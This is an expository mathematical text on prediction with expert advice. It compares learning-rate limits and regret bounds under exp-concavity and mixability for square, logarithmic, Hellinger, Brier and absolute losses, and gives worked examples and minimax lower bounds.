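Square loss is at a disadvantage to logarithmic loss on the same forecasts because the forecaster must announce a single number instead of a mixture of distributions. Suppose each expert predicts a temperature y by announcing a normal distribution with mean fᵢ and standard deviation 1. The expert's logarithmic loss, computed from the probability density, is half the square loss of the point forecast fᵢ, ½(fᵢ − y)², plus a constant. If the forecaster may announce a weighted mixture of the experts' distributions, η = 1 is admissible even when the temperatures are unbounded. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) uses the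 more general fact that the logarithmic loss of a mixture is exp-concave in the mixing weights for every η ≤ 1.

A forecaster who must predict a single temperature has to replace the mixture of the experts' bell curves with one bell curve centered at their average forecast. Near the experts' forecasts, the single curve is at least as high as the mixture. Far away it can be much lower, because the nearest expert's curve makes up almost all of the mixture there. Averaging at η = 1 is safe only if all the forecasts are within one standard deviation of the outcome, which is the limit B = 1 for half the square loss.

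### Units

Each constant changes with the scale of its loss, so the constants 2 for square loss and 1 for relative entropy do not show that square loss is twice as hard. For temperatures, changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit turns a span of 40 degrees into 72 degrees, and the bound rises from 7,368 to 23,873 squared degrees.

One way to compare the regret bounds for square loss and logarithmic loss on a common scale is to divide each by the per-round loss of a forecaster who always predicts 0.5 for a binary outcome. That forecaster loses 0.25 per round under square loss and 0.693 under logarithmic loss. With ten experts, the square-loss bound of 4.6 equals 18.4 rounds of the forecaster's loss, and the logarithmic-loss bound of 2.3 equals 3.3 rounds. On this scale the square-loss bound is more than five times as large, though a different reference forecast would give a different ratio.

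Data compression uses base-2 logarithms, so logarithmic loss is in bits. One nat, the unit of the natural logarithm, is 1/ln 2 = 1.443 bits. The largest η is therefore ln 2 = 0.693, and the regret bound is (ln N)/(ln 2) = log₂ N, or 3.32 bits for ten experts. Each expert's weight is unchanged and equals 2^(−L), where L is the expert's loss in bits.

### Hellinger loss and absolute loss

When the outcome is 1, Hellinger loss is 1 − √p. Its slope is −1/(2√p) and its curvature is 1/(4p√p), so

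ℓ″/(ℓ′)² = 1/√p.

The smallest value of this ratio is 1, at p = 1. By symmetry the limit is the same when the outcome is 0. For fractional outcomes,

4ℓ″ = √y/(p√p) + √(1 − y)/((1 − p)√(1 − p))

4(ℓ′)² = (√(y/p) − √((1 − y)/(1 − p)))² ≤ y/p + (1 − y)/(1 − p).

Each term in the first line is at least as large as the matching term on the right of the second, since y and p are at most 1. The largest learning rate under averaging is therefore η = 1 for all outcomes. *Online Learning and Bregman Divergences* (Warmuth, 2006) lists the resulting constants for averaging as 1 for relative entropy, 2 for square loss and 1 for Hellinger loss.

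For Hellinger loss, η is limited by predictions that are almost exactly right, whereas for square loss it is limited by the worst errors. Hellinger loss still has a slope of −1/2 when the prediction is almost exactly right. It becomes infinitely steep as p approaches zero, but this doesn't limit η because the curvature rises even faster. Excluding extreme forecasts therefore raises η very little for Hellinger loss, to only 1.05 if events are yes-or-no and probabilities stay between 0.1 and 0.9.

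Absolute loss has no admissible η, even on a narrower range, because when the outcome is 1 the loss is linear with nonzero slope on every interval.

### What happens above the limit

If η is above the limit, the regret of the weighted average forecaster can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This happens for square loss on [0, 1] with η = 1, twice the limit, when the outcome is always 1 and two experts, A and B, start with equal weights. In odd rounds A predicts 0 and B predicts 0.2, and in even rounds they swap. Over each pair of rounds both experts lose 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, so their weights are equal again. The forecaster loses about 1.652, so its regret grows by about 0.012 every two rounds.

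In the first round the forecaster predicts 0.1 and loses 0.810. B does better, so its share rises to 58.9%, but B predicts 0 in the second round. The forecaster then predicts 0.082 and loses 0.842. Its total loss for the pair of rounds is 1.652, 0.012 more than either expert's. This repeats in every later pair, and after 10,000 rounds the regret is 62, although (ln N)/η would be only 0.69. With η = 1/2 on the same sequence, the forecaster loses 1.636 per pair, less than either expert.

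The two forecasts at η = 1 are in the tail of the bell, where Jensen's inequality points the other way. For any η above 1/2, some predictions near 0 are in the tail when the outcome is 1, and two experts who take turns there make the regret grow in the same steady way. The limit of 1/2 is therefore exact for averaging with a fixed learning rate. (A different way of combining the forecasts allows η = 2, which improves the constant fourfold.)

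Setting η too high does limited damage when losses lie between 0 and 1, because the general regret bound (ln N)/η + nη/8 still applies. That bound does not cover logarithmic loss, where an easy mistake is to measure the loss in bits but leave η at 1. Suppose every event happens, and two experts alternate between predicting 0.2 and 0.8, with one predicting 0.2 whenever the other predicts 0.8. Each expert loses 2.64 bits per pair of rounds, and so does a forecaster using the correct η = ln 2. With η = 1, the forecaster loses 2.88 bits per pair, and its regret after 10,000 rounds is about 1,185 bits, whereas the correct rate guarantees at most 1 bit.

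A wrong assumption about the range has the same effect as a wrong η. Suppose that the temperature forecaster assumes a range from 0 to 40 degrees and sets η = 1/3200. Two experts with equal weights predict 0 and 40, the forecaster predicts 20, and a faulty thermometer reads 100. The forecaster loses 6,400 and the better expert loses 3,600, so this single reading causes a regret of 2,800, which exceeds the bound of 3200 ln 2 ≈ 2,218 for the whole game. Allowing for errors of up to 100 degrees from the start would have kept the regret within the bound, but it requires η = 1/20,000, which raises the bound to 13,863.

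The table lists the limits for the weighted average forecaster. The regret bound is the constant times ln N, in the units of the loss.

| Loss | Range | Largest η | Regret constant | Bound for ten experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Square | interval of width R | 1/(2R²) | 2R² | 4.6R² |
| Square | unlimited | none | none | none |
| Brier (summed over outcomes) | any list of probabilities | 1/4 | 4 | 9.2 |
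| Relative entropy | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Logarithmic, in nats | any list of probabilities | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Logarithmic, in bits | any list of probabilities | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | 1.443 | 3.3 |
| Hellinger | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Absolute | 0 to 1 | none | none | none |

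## Mixability: larger learning rates without plain averaging

The regret bound (ln N)/η holds whenever the forecaster's loss never exceeds the mix loss. For square loss, averaging the experts' forecasts meets this condition up to η = 1/2. A forecaster that keeps the same exponential weights but chooses its prediction differently can use η = 2, which cuts the regret bound from 2 ln N to ½ ln N.

Before the outcome appears, the forecaster does not know what the mix loss will be, but it can compute one for each possible outcome. Let vᵢ be expert i's share of the total weight, and let

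m(y) = −(1/η) ln(v₁ exp(−ηℓ(f₁, y)) + … + v_N exp(−ηℓ(f_N, y))).

The aggregating forecaster, Vovk's method from 1990, announces any prediction p that satisfies

ℓ(p, y) ≤ m(y) for every possible outcome y.

A loss is η-mixable if such a p exists for every choice of forecasts and weights. The rest of the earlier proof is unchanged, so the regret is at most (ln N)/η.

If a loss is η-exp-concave, the weighted average satisfies all of these inequalities, so the loss is also η-mixable. The converse is false, since square loss is η-mixable but not η-exp-concave when 1/2 < η ≤ 2. Vovk notes that the method also generalizes Cover's universal portfolio, a rule for dividing money among assets.

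### Square loss at η = 2

Suppose one expert has 90% of the weight and predicts 0, while another has 10% and predicts 1. With square loss and η = 2, the two mix losses are

m(0) = −½ ln(0.9 + 0.1e⁻²) = 0.045

m(1) = −½ ln(0.9e⁻² + 0.1) = 0.753.

The weighted average of the forecasts is 0.1. If the outcome is 0, predicting 0.1 loses 0.01, which is within the limit. If the outcome is 1, it loses 0.81, which is above the limit of 0.753 for that outcome, so averaging fails.

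A slightly higher prediction fixes the problem, because the loss when the outcome is 0 is still below its limit. The forecaster needs p² ≤ 0.045 for outcome 0 and (1 − p)² ≤ 0.753 for outcome 1, and every p from about 0.132 to 0.213 satisfies both.

One way to choose within this range is to leave the same margin for both outcomes. Setting m(0) − p² equal to m(1) − (1 − p)² gives

p = ½ + (m(0) − m(1))/2,

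which is 0.146 in the example. The forecaster then loses 0.021 or 0.729, in either case 0.024 less than the mix loss. If all the forecasts lie between 0 and 1, so does this prediction. It takes two weighted sums per round, so it is hardly more work than averaging.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the same idea works for any mixable loss. Their greedy forecaster chooses the prediction p that minimizes the maximum of ℓ(p, y) − m(y) over all outcomes y. If some prediction keeps this difference at or below zero for every outcome, the greedy prediction does too.

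When averaging fails, the excess loss can add up over many rounds. In the earlier sequence, every outcome is 1 and two experts take turns predicting 0 and 0.2, so each expert loses 1.64 per pair of rounds. At η = 2, the weighted average forecaster predicts 0.100 and then 0.065 in each pair. It loses about 1.683 per pair, and its regret after 10,000 rounds is about 217. The aggregating forecaster, using the formula above, predicts 0.116 and then 0.081. It loses 1.628 per pair, and its total loss after 10,000 rounds is about 62 less than either expert's.

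A forecaster with a better guarantee can still have a higher loss on some sequences. In the three-round example with experts A and B, the aggregating forecaster at η = 2 has a regret bound of 0.347, compared with 1.386 for averaging at η = 1/2. But its actual regret is 0.211, compared with 0.173 for averaging.

The choice of prediction within the allowed range does not affect the bound, but it does affect the actual loss. *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* measured this on simulated sequences of 100 yes-or-no outcomes under square loss. It compared two hypothetical rules that saw each outcome before predicting, where one chose the best allowed prediction and the other the worst. The gap between them was large relative to the regret bound with two experts who always predicted 0 and 1, but very small with 101 constant experts spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two practical rules, plain averaging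 and one that keeps the two possible losses in the same ratio as m(0) and m(1), gave nearly the same regret throughout.

### Why the average alone is not enough

It might seem that some correction to the average would always give an allowed prediction, for example a rule that turns 0.1 into 0.146. Haussler and colleagues rule this out for square loss at η = 2 with two cases that have the same average:

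| Forecasts | Weights | Average | Allowed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.7 | 2/7 and 5/7 | 0.5 | 0.524 to 0.544 |
| 0.3 and 1 | 5/7 and 2/7 | 0.5 | 0.456 to 0.476 |

The second case is the mirror image of the first, so its allowed range lies on the other side of 0.5, and no prediction is allowed in both cases. A rule that uses only the average forecast would make the same prediction in both, so it would fall outside the allowed range in at least one. The mix losses depend on how the forecasts are spread as well as on their average.

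### A geometric test for yes-or-no outcomes

When there are only two outcomes, a picture shows whether a loss is mixable. For each prediction p, plot the point

(exp(−ηℓ(p, 0)), exp(−ηℓ(p, 1))).

The first coordinate is the fraction of its weight that an expert predicting p would keep after outcome 0, and the second is the fraction it would keep after outcome 1, so larger values are better. As p goes from 0 to 1, the points trace a curve, which runs from (1, 0.135) to (0.135, 1) under square loss with η = 2.

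The experts' forecasts are points on this curve, and the weighted mean of those points has coordinates exp(−ηm(0)) and exp(−ηm(1)). The forecaster needs a point on the curve at least as far right and at least as high as this mean. In the example with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is (0.914, 0.222). The prediction 0.1 is at (0.980, 0.198), which is too low, but 0.146 is at (0.958, 0.233), which meets both requirements.

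Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that a loss ℓ is η-mixable exactly when the set of points (exp(−ηa), exp(−ηb)) is convex, where (a, b) ranges over all pairs of losses for which some prediction p has ℓ(p, 0) ≤ a and ℓ(p, 1) ≤ b. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

If the set is convex, the weighted mean of the experts' points lies inside it, so some prediction does at least as well as the mean on both outcomes. If the curve bends inwards somewhere, two experts' points can lie at the ends of the bend. Some weighted mean of those points then lies outside the set, and no prediction does as well as that mean on both outcomes.

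Mixability depends only on the shape of the curve, not on which value of p belongs to which point. Exp-concavity is stricter because it constrains each coordinate separately as a function of p.

For logarithmic loss with η = 1, the points (1 − p, p) form a straight line. The line just meets the condition for mixability, because any larger η bends it inwards. The weighted mean lies on the line, so the average is again the only allowed prediction, and mixability brings no improvement.

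### The largest learning rate

Write ℓ₀(p) for ℓ(p, 0) and ℓ₁(p) for ℓ(p, 1), and suppose that ℓ₀ rises and ℓ₁ falls as p increases. The point on the curve then moves to the left and upwards. For the curve to bulge outwards, it must not get steeper along the way. Its steepness is

(−ℓ₁′/ℓ₀′) exp(η(ℓ₀ − ℓ₁)).

Taking the logarithm and requiring its derivative to be at most zero gives

η ≤ (ℓ₀″/ℓ₀′ − ℓ₁″/ℓ₁′) / (ℓ₀′ − ℓ₁′).

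The largest η is the smallest value of the right-hand side over all p between 0 and 1. Haussler and colleagues derived an equivalent formula for the regret constant 1/η and proved that no forecaster can guarantee a smaller constant when N and n are large.

For square loss, ℓ₀″/ℓ₀′ = 1/p and ℓ₁″/ℓ₁′ = −1/(1 − p), while ℓ₀′ − ℓ₁′ = 2p + 2(1 − p) = 2. The condition becomes

η ≤ 1/(2p(1 − p)).

The right-hand side is smallest at p = 1/2, where it equals 2.

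For logarithmic loss, the numerator and the denominator are both 1/p + 1/(1 − p), so the ratio is 1 at every p. For Hellinger loss, the formula gives

η ≤ 1/(p√(1 − p) + (1 − p)√p),

which is smallest at p = 1/2, where it equals √2. Absolute loss has no second derivative to offer, so the right-hand side is zero and no positive η works.

| Loss | Largest η, averaging | Regret constant | Largest η, aggregating | Regret constant | Bound for ten experts, aggregating |
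|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1.2 |
| Relative entropy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Hellinger | 1 | 1 | √2 | 0.71 | 1.6 |
| Absolute | none | none | none | none | none |

If predictions and outcomes lie in an interval of width R, the limit for square loss becomes η = 2/R² and the regret bound becomes (R²/2) ln N. For the weather station, with a span of 40 degrees and ten experts, the bound falls from 7,368 to 1,842 squared degrees.

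For square loss, the largest errors set the limit on the learning rate under averaging, while the limit under mixability comes from predictions near 1/2, where the curve is closest to losing its outward bend. Restricting the experts to probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore raises the limit for averaging from 0.5 to 1.39 but leaves the limit for the aggregating forecaster at 2.

Rare events show the opposite pattern. If no expert ever gives a yes-or-no event a probability above 0.1, the formula needs to hold only up to p = 0.1, which allows η = 1/(2 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 5.6 and lowers the regret constant to 0.18. The constant for plain averaging remains 2, because an expert who predicts 0 still has an error of 1 when the event happens.

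Haussler and colleagues report a smaller improvement when every expert predicts exactly 0 or 1, with the constant for square loss falling from 0.5 to about 0.41. They do not consider this setting natural, because the forecaster may predict intermediate values and the experts may not.

### Outcomes between 0 and 1

The geometric test covers only outcomes of 0 and 1. Under square loss, though, a prediction that satisfies the two inequalities at y = 0 and y = 1 satisfies them for every outcome in between. Haussler and colleagues prove this by writing the requirement ℓ(p, y) ≤ m(y) as

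exp(ηℓ(p, y)) × (v₁ exp(−ηℓ(f₁, y)) + … + v_N exp(−ηℓ(f_N, y))) ≤ 1.

For square loss, the left-hand side is a weighted sum of terms of the form

exp(η(p² − fᵢ² − 2y(p − fᵢ))).

The y² terms have cancelled, so each exponent is linear in y. The exponential of a linear function is convex, and so is a weighted sum of such functions. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so if the left-hand side is at most 1 at y = 0 and at y = 1, it is at most 1 everywhere between them. The forecaster can therefore use η = 2 and the same prediction formula when outcomes are fractions.

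This confirms the value given in the main text of Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's book, η = 2 for all outcomes between 0 and 1. The book is inconsistent on this point because the main text leaves one step to an exercise that assumes η ≤ 1/2.

The step itself needs a different argument, however. The book relies on the claim that the difference

exp(−η(p − y)²) − (v₁ exp(−η(f₁ − y)²) + … + v_N exp(−η(f_N − y)²))

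is concave in y for any fixed p and any fixed forecasts and weights. With a single expert, swapping p and f₁ reverses the sign of this difference. A function and its negative can both be concave only if the function is a straight line, and this one isn't when p and f₁ differ. The claim therefore fails for every η, including those up to 1/2. Haussler and colleagues avoid the problem by using a product instead of a difference.

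Their argument also works for relative entropy loss, where the entropy of the outcome cancels and leaves an exponent that is linear in y. It does not work for Hellinger loss, because the outcome enters through square roots that do not cancel. The value √2 in the table is for binary outcomes.

### Several outcomes: the Brier loss

A forecast for a football match gives the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. The Brier loss is the sum of the squared errors, so a forecast of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) has a loss of 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8 if the home team wins.

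*Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2007) shows that the largest learning rate for the Brier loss is η = 1 and gives an explicit way to choose the prediction. Every expert starts with weight 1, and each round has four steps.

1. For each possible outcome k, compute G_k = −ln(w₁ exp(−ℓ(f₁, k)) + … + w_N exp(−ℓ(f_N, k))), where wᵢ is expert i's current weight.
2. Find the number s for which the positive values among s − G₁, s − G₂, … add up to 2.
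3. Give outcome k the probability (s − G_k)/2, or zero if s − G_k is negative.
4. When the outcome appears, multiply each expert's weight by exp(−that expert's loss).

Exactly one s always exists, because the sum in step 2 is zero for small s and then rises without limit. The weights don't have to add up to 1. Doubling all of them lowers s and every G_k by ln 2, so the probabilities don't change.

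Suppose two experts each have weight 1/2, so that G_k is the mix loss for outcome k. Expert A assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three outcomes of a match, and expert B assigns 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The three mix losses add up to 2.178, so 3s − 2.178 = 2 and s = 1.393.

| Result | Mix loss | Average forecast | Its loss | Vovk and Zhdanov's forecast | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
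| Home win | 0.396 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.498 | 0.378 |
| Draw | 0.920 | 0.250 | 0.875 | 0.236 | 0.902 |
| Away win | 0.862 | 0.250 | 0.875 | 0.265 | 0.844 |

The average forecast loses too much if the away team wins. Vovk and Zhdanov's forecast moves a little probability from the draw to the away win, and its loss is 0.018 below the mix loss whatever the result.

The limit η = 1 does not depend on the number of outcomes. Vovk and Zhdanov prove this by extending the geometric test. With M outcomes, the forecasts trace a surface in M dimensions instead of a curve, and the surface has to bulge outwards everywhere. At the forecast (p₁, …, p_M), the surface's Gauss–Kronecker curvature has the same sign as ∑_k p_k ∏_{j≠k} (1 − 2ηp_j), where k and j range over the outcomes.

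At the forecast (1/2, 1/2, 0, …, 0), this sum equals 1 − η. For η above 1, the sum is negative at this forecast and nearby ones, so the surface has the wrong curvature there. For η below 1, Vovk and Zhdanov show that the sum is positive for every forecast that gives all outcomes some probability. The case η = 1 then follows by continuity.

The regret is therefore at most ln N, compared with 4 ln N for averaging at η = 1/4. Vovk and Zhdanov give a weaker bound for averaging, (16/3) ln N with three outcomes, because they use a result for forecasts anywhere in a ball. The smallest ball containing all lists of three probabilities is wider than the set of lists, so their bound allows for errors that cannot occur.

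With two outcomes, the Brier loss is twice the square loss, which is the only reason the limit on the learning rate is 1 instead of 2. The regret bound therefore doubles from ½ ln N to ln N. The weights are the same with either loss, and the four steps above reduce to the formula p = ½ + (m(0) − m(1))/2.

### Averaging on a different scale

Exp-concavity depends on how predictions are encoded as numbers, but mixability does not. Suppose that everyone reports the square root q of a probability instead of the probability itself. When the outcome is 1, square loss becomes (1 − q²)², which is not convex for q below 0.577, so the loss is not exp-concave in q for any η. It is still 2-mixable because the predictions give the same pairs of losses for outcomes 0 and 1 as before.

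A well-chosen scale can have the opposite effect and make averaging work at the full mixable rate. The forecaster converts each expert's probability p into a number ψ(p), averages those numbers with the usual weights, and converts the result back into a probability. The function ψ is a link function. *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* proves that, with two outcomes, every η-mixable proper loss has a link function that makes it η-exp-concave with the same η. (A loss for probability forecasts is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected loss.) One such link is

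ψ(p) = exp(−ηℓ(p, 1)) − exp(−ηℓ(p, 0)).

The idea comes from a geometric construction by Tim van Erven. On the curve from the mixability test, ψ(p) is the second coordinate minus the first. Averaging these differences gives the difference for the weighted mean of the experts' points. To convert this back to a prediction, the forecaster moves from that mean along a 45-degree line, which changes both coordinates equally, until it reaches the curve. If the curve bulges outwards, this move lowers neither coordinate, so the prediction is allowed for both outcomes.

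In the example with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and η = 2, the experts' predictions of 0 and 1 become −0.865 and 0.865. Their weighted average is −0.692, which converts back to a probability of 0.170. This is within the allowed range of 0.132 to 0.213.

*Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* derives a second link by comparing the curvature of a loss with that of logarithmic loss. For square loss, this link is 3p² − 2p³, up to a constant factor. It maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, so the average on this scale is 0.1, which converts back to 0.196 and is also in the allowed range. For logarithmic loss, both links are straight-line functions of p, so averaging on either scale is the same as averaging the probabilities.

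Links are mainly useful for losses without a simple formula for the aggregating prediction. Converting back may require solving an equation numerically, but with two outcomes this is easy because ψ is increasing, so bisection works.

With three or more outcomes, van Erven's construction can fail because the line from the weighted mean may miss the surface. This happens for the Brier loss at η = 1 with two equally weighted experts, one certain of a home win and the other certain of a draw. After either of those results, the experts keep an average of 0.568 of their weight, and after an away win they keep 0.135. The construction needs a forecast that would leave an expert who made it with equal fractions of weight after a home win or a draw, and 0.432 less after an away win. When the first two fractions are equal, they exceed the third by at most 0.383, at (1/2, 1/2, 0), so no probability forecast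 meets this requirement. The four-step method still works and predicts (1/2, 1/2, 0).

*Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* offers two partial remedies. The first replaces the loss with an approximation that has a suitable link and differs from the original only for forecasts that give some outcome a probability near zero. This region can be made arbitrarily small. The second uses the canonical link, which makes any mixable proper loss exp-concave, but sometimes with a smaller η. For the Brier loss, the canonical link is a linear function of the probabilities, so using it is equivalent to plain averaging and brings the learning rate back to 1/4. The paper leaves open whether some other link could preserve the full rate for every mixable proper loss with three or more outcomes.

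## Losses that rule out logarithmic regret, and lower bounds

Absolute loss has slope but no curvature, so it is neither exp-concave nor mixable. Suppose two experts with equal weights predict 0 and 1. At η = 1 the mix loss is −ln((1 + e⁻¹)/2) = 0.380 for either outcome. A forecaster who predicts p loses p if the outcome is 0 and 1 − p if it is 1. These two losses add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, which exceeds the mix loss. The same argument holds for every η > 0, because the mix loss is always below 0.5.

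The proof of the bound (ln N)/η therefore fails, but some other forecaster might still keep its regret below a constant. Ruling that out requires outcomes and advice that give every forecaster high regret, and coin flips are enough to generate them.

### Coin flips

If each outcome is a fair coin flip, a forecaster who predicts p loses p or 1 − p with equal probability, so the expected loss is 0.5 whatever p is. Every forecaster therefore has an expected loss of n/2 after n rounds.

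Now let each of the N experts also predict 0 or 1 by flipping a coin. An expert's total loss is its number of wrong guesses, which has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. None of the experts has any skill, but regret compares the forecaster with the luckiest of them. The totals are nearly normal for large n, and the lowest of N independent normal values lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the mean when N is large. The luckiest expert therefore loses about

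n/2 − (√n/2) × √(2 ln N) = n/2 − √((n/2) ln N).

The forecaster's expected regret is about √((n/2) ln N). The worst case is at least as bad as the average, so for every forecaster there are outcomes and advice that cause at least this much regret.

Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) proved the lower bound this way in *How to Use Expert Advice*. It has the same leading term as the upper bound for the weighted average forecaster, so that term cannot be improved in either bound when n and N are both large. The bounds are further apart when there are few experts. In 10,000 rounds, the luckiest of ten experts is on average 1.54 standard deviations ahead, less than the large-N approximation of √(2 ln 10) ≈ 2.15. Coin flips therefore cause an average regret of 77, while the upper bound is 107.3. With a thousand experts, the regret is 162 and the bound is 186.

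Knowing the experts' predictions in advance doesn't help the forecaster, since the experts can flip all their coins before the game starts. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues solved this version exactly. For any fixed table of predictions, the optimal forecaster's regret on every sequence of outcomes is n/2 minus the expected loss of the best expert when the outcomes are coin flips. If the experts always predict 0 and 1 and the game lasts two rounds, the optimal forecaster predicts 0.5 and then repeats the first outcome. Its regret is 0.5 on all four sequences. Over n rounds, the regret against these two experts is about √(n/(2π)), or 39.9 for n = 10,000.

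Experts who react to earlier rounds can be slightly harder to compete with. With three experts and four rounds, the minimax regret is 17/16 instead of 1.

### Quantile loss and zero-one loss

A shop that wants enough stock on 90% of days needs to predict a level that demand will exceed on only 10% of days. Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, is suited to such forecasts. For a target probability τ, it equals τ(y − p) when the outcome y is above the prediction p and (1 − τ)(p − y) when it is below. With τ = 0.9, the loss for predicting one unit too low is nine times the loss for predicting one unit too high.

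Both branches are straight lines, so the coin-flip argument works again with a biased coin. Let the outcome be 1 with probability 1 − τ and 0 otherwise. The expected loss of a prediction p is

τ × (1 − τ)p + (1 − τ) × τ(1 − p) = τ(1 − τ),

which is the same for every p. Experts who guess 0 or 1 at random therefore do as well on average as any forecaster, and the luckiest does better. A general lower bound by Haussler and colleagues gives a regret of about √(τ(1 − τ)) × √((n/2) ln N) here. For τ = 0.9 this is 0.3 times the figure for absolute loss.

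Under zero-one loss, worst-case regret grows linearly. The forecaster must predict 0 or 1 and loses 1 when wrong, so if the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, the forecaster loses n over n rounds. Suppose one expert always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1. Exactly one of them is wrong in each round, so the better one loses at most n/2. The regret is therefore at least n/2, which is 5,000 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 39.9 against the same experts under absolute loss.

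Randomisation removes this difference. If the outcome cannot depend on that round's random draw, the expected loss of a random guess is absolute loss, so expected regret is again of order √n.

### How curvature limits the damage

Under a curved loss, random guessing has a cost. Suppose that the outcomes are fair coin flips and the loss is square loss. The best prediction is ½, which loses 0.25 in every round. Let each expert predict ½ + h or ½ − h at random. In each round it loses 0.25 + h², plus or minus h. After n rounds an expert is on average nh² behind the forecaster, but the luckiest of N experts makes up about h√(2n ln N). The expected regret is about

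h√(2n ln N) − nh².

Luck matters little when h is small, because the experts barely differ, and the penalty nh² outweighs it when h is large. The best choice is h = √(ln N/(2n)), or 0.011 for ten experts and 10,000 rounds. Luck then contributes ln N and the penalty subtracts half of that, leaving ½ ln N, which equals the upper bound for the aggregating forecaster. Under absolute loss there is no penalty, so h can be as large as ½ and the regret grows with n.

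Haussler and colleagues applied this construction to losses in general, with yes-or-no outcomes. Write ℓ₀(p) and ℓ₁(p) for the losses after outcomes 0 and 1, let q be the probability of outcome 1, and let p be the best prediction for that q. The experts predict slightly above or below p at random. For large n and N, the construction yields a regret of about R(p) ln N, where

R(p) = [(1 − q)(ℓ₀′)² + q(ℓ₁′)²] / [(1 − q)ℓ₀″ + qℓ₁″].

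R(p) is the average squared slope divided by the average curvature. Exp-concavity limits the ratio of squared slope to curvature for each outcome separately. For square loss, the ratio for a single outcome reaches 2 when the prediction is 0 and the outcome is 1. But 0 is the best prediction only if the outcome is never 1, so this case has no weight in the average, and R(p) never exceeds ½.

### The classification

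For p to be the best prediction, the expected slope (1 − q)ℓ₀′ + qℓ₁′ must be zero. This determines q, and the denominator of R(p) then has the same sign as

S(p) = ℓ₀′ℓ₁″ − ℓ₁′ℓ₀″.

S(p) is 4 for square loss, 1/(p²(1 − p)²) for logarithmic loss, and zero everywhere for absolute loss. Haussler and colleagues classify losses by S(p). They assume that ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are twice differentiable, and that as p increases, ℓ₀ rises from zero and ℓ₁ falls to zero. Let c be the least upper bound of R(p) for p between 0 and 1.

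- If S is positive everywhere and c is finite, the minimax regret is at most c ln N. It is also at least (c − o(1)) ln N, where o(1) vanishes as n and N grow.
- If S is zero on a whole interval, or negative anywhere, the minimax regret is at least of order √(n ln N).
- If S is zero at a single point, their 1994 technical report gives a lower bound of order n^(1/2−ε) √(ln N) for every ε > 0.

The constant c is the same as the aggregating forecaster's regret constant, 1/η.

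Haussler and colleagues interpret the sign of S in terms of best predictions. When S is positive everywhere, each probability q has exactly one best prediction. Under square loss, it is q itself. Under absolute loss, the best prediction is 0 if q is below ½ and 1 if q is above ½, but at q = ½ all predictions are equally good. When two different predictions are both best for the same q, experts can choose between them at random without raising their expected loss, and the luckiest expert gains an amount of order √n.

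A negative S leads to the same situation. If S is negative at p, then p is not the best prediction for any q. As q rises from 0 to 1, the best prediction must therefore jump over p, and at the q where it jumps, there is a best prediction on each side of p.

### An isolated zero

The lower bound for a single zero of S is too strong as stated. The proof uses experts that predict h above or below the zero, with h = n^(−ε). Their penalty per round is small compared with h², but the proof includes it once instead of n times.

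A counterexample is absolute loss plus (p − ½)⁴ − 1/16, for which S(p) = 24(p − ½)². Let V be the weighted variance of the experts' forecasts in a round. Averaging the forecasts reduces the fourth-power term by at least V²/3. For η ≤ 1, the mix loss is at most (9/4)ηV below the experts' average loss, because the slope never exceeds 3/2. The averaged forecast therefore exceeds the mix loss by at most

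(9/4)ηV − V²/3 ≤ 3.8η².

The regret over n rounds is at most (ln N)/η + 3.8nη². With η proportional to ((ln N)/n)^(1/3), this upper bound is of order n^(1/3) (ln N)^(2/3), which is below the stated lower bound whenever ε is less than 1/6. For ten experts and a hundred million rounds, the upper bound is about 2,390, compared with 10,730 for the general square-root bound.

We can still draw the weaker conclusion that no bound of the form c ln N is possible. For each p near the zero of S, R(p) ln N is a lower bound on the regret, up to a vanishing error, and R(p) grows without limit as p approaches that zero.

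### The undecided loss

Haussler and colleagues describe an artificial family of losses that their theorems leave undecided. One member charges 1/p − 1 if the event happens and 1/(1 − p) − 1 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.01 loses 99 when it happens, compared with 4.6 under logarithmic loss. S is positive everywhere, but

R(p) = ½ (p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p)

grows without limit near 0 and 1, because the squared slope outgrows the curvature there. If all experts keep their probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, R(p) is at most 49.5 and the regret is at most 49.5 ln N.

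Two results in *The Weak Aggregating Algorithm and Weak Mixability* (Kalnishkan and Vyugin, 2007) narrow down the answer for the unrestricted loss. The older one, which they credit to Vovk, is that a forecaster can keep its regret below a constant, even against just two experts, only if the loss is mixable. Their own theorem, for yes-or-no outcomes, concerns the set of all pairs of finite numbers (u, v) such that some prediction loses at most u after outcome 0 and at most v after outcome 1. Regret can grow more slowly than n exactly when this set is convex.

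R(p) is unbounded for the undecided loss, so the loss is not mixable and its minimax regret grows without limit. The regret grows more slowly than n because the loss's set of pairs is convex. Neither result gives the exact rate.

For bounded losses with a convex set of pairs, Kalnishkan and Vyugin use exponential weights with a learning rate that shrinks like 1/√t. The forecaster chooses a prediction whose loss for each outcome is at most the experts' weighted average loss. If losses never exceed M, the regret is at most 2M√(n ln N). For unbounded losses, the forecaster first replaces each extreme forecast with one whose losses are bounded and at most ε higher for every outcome. It then reduces ε in stages.

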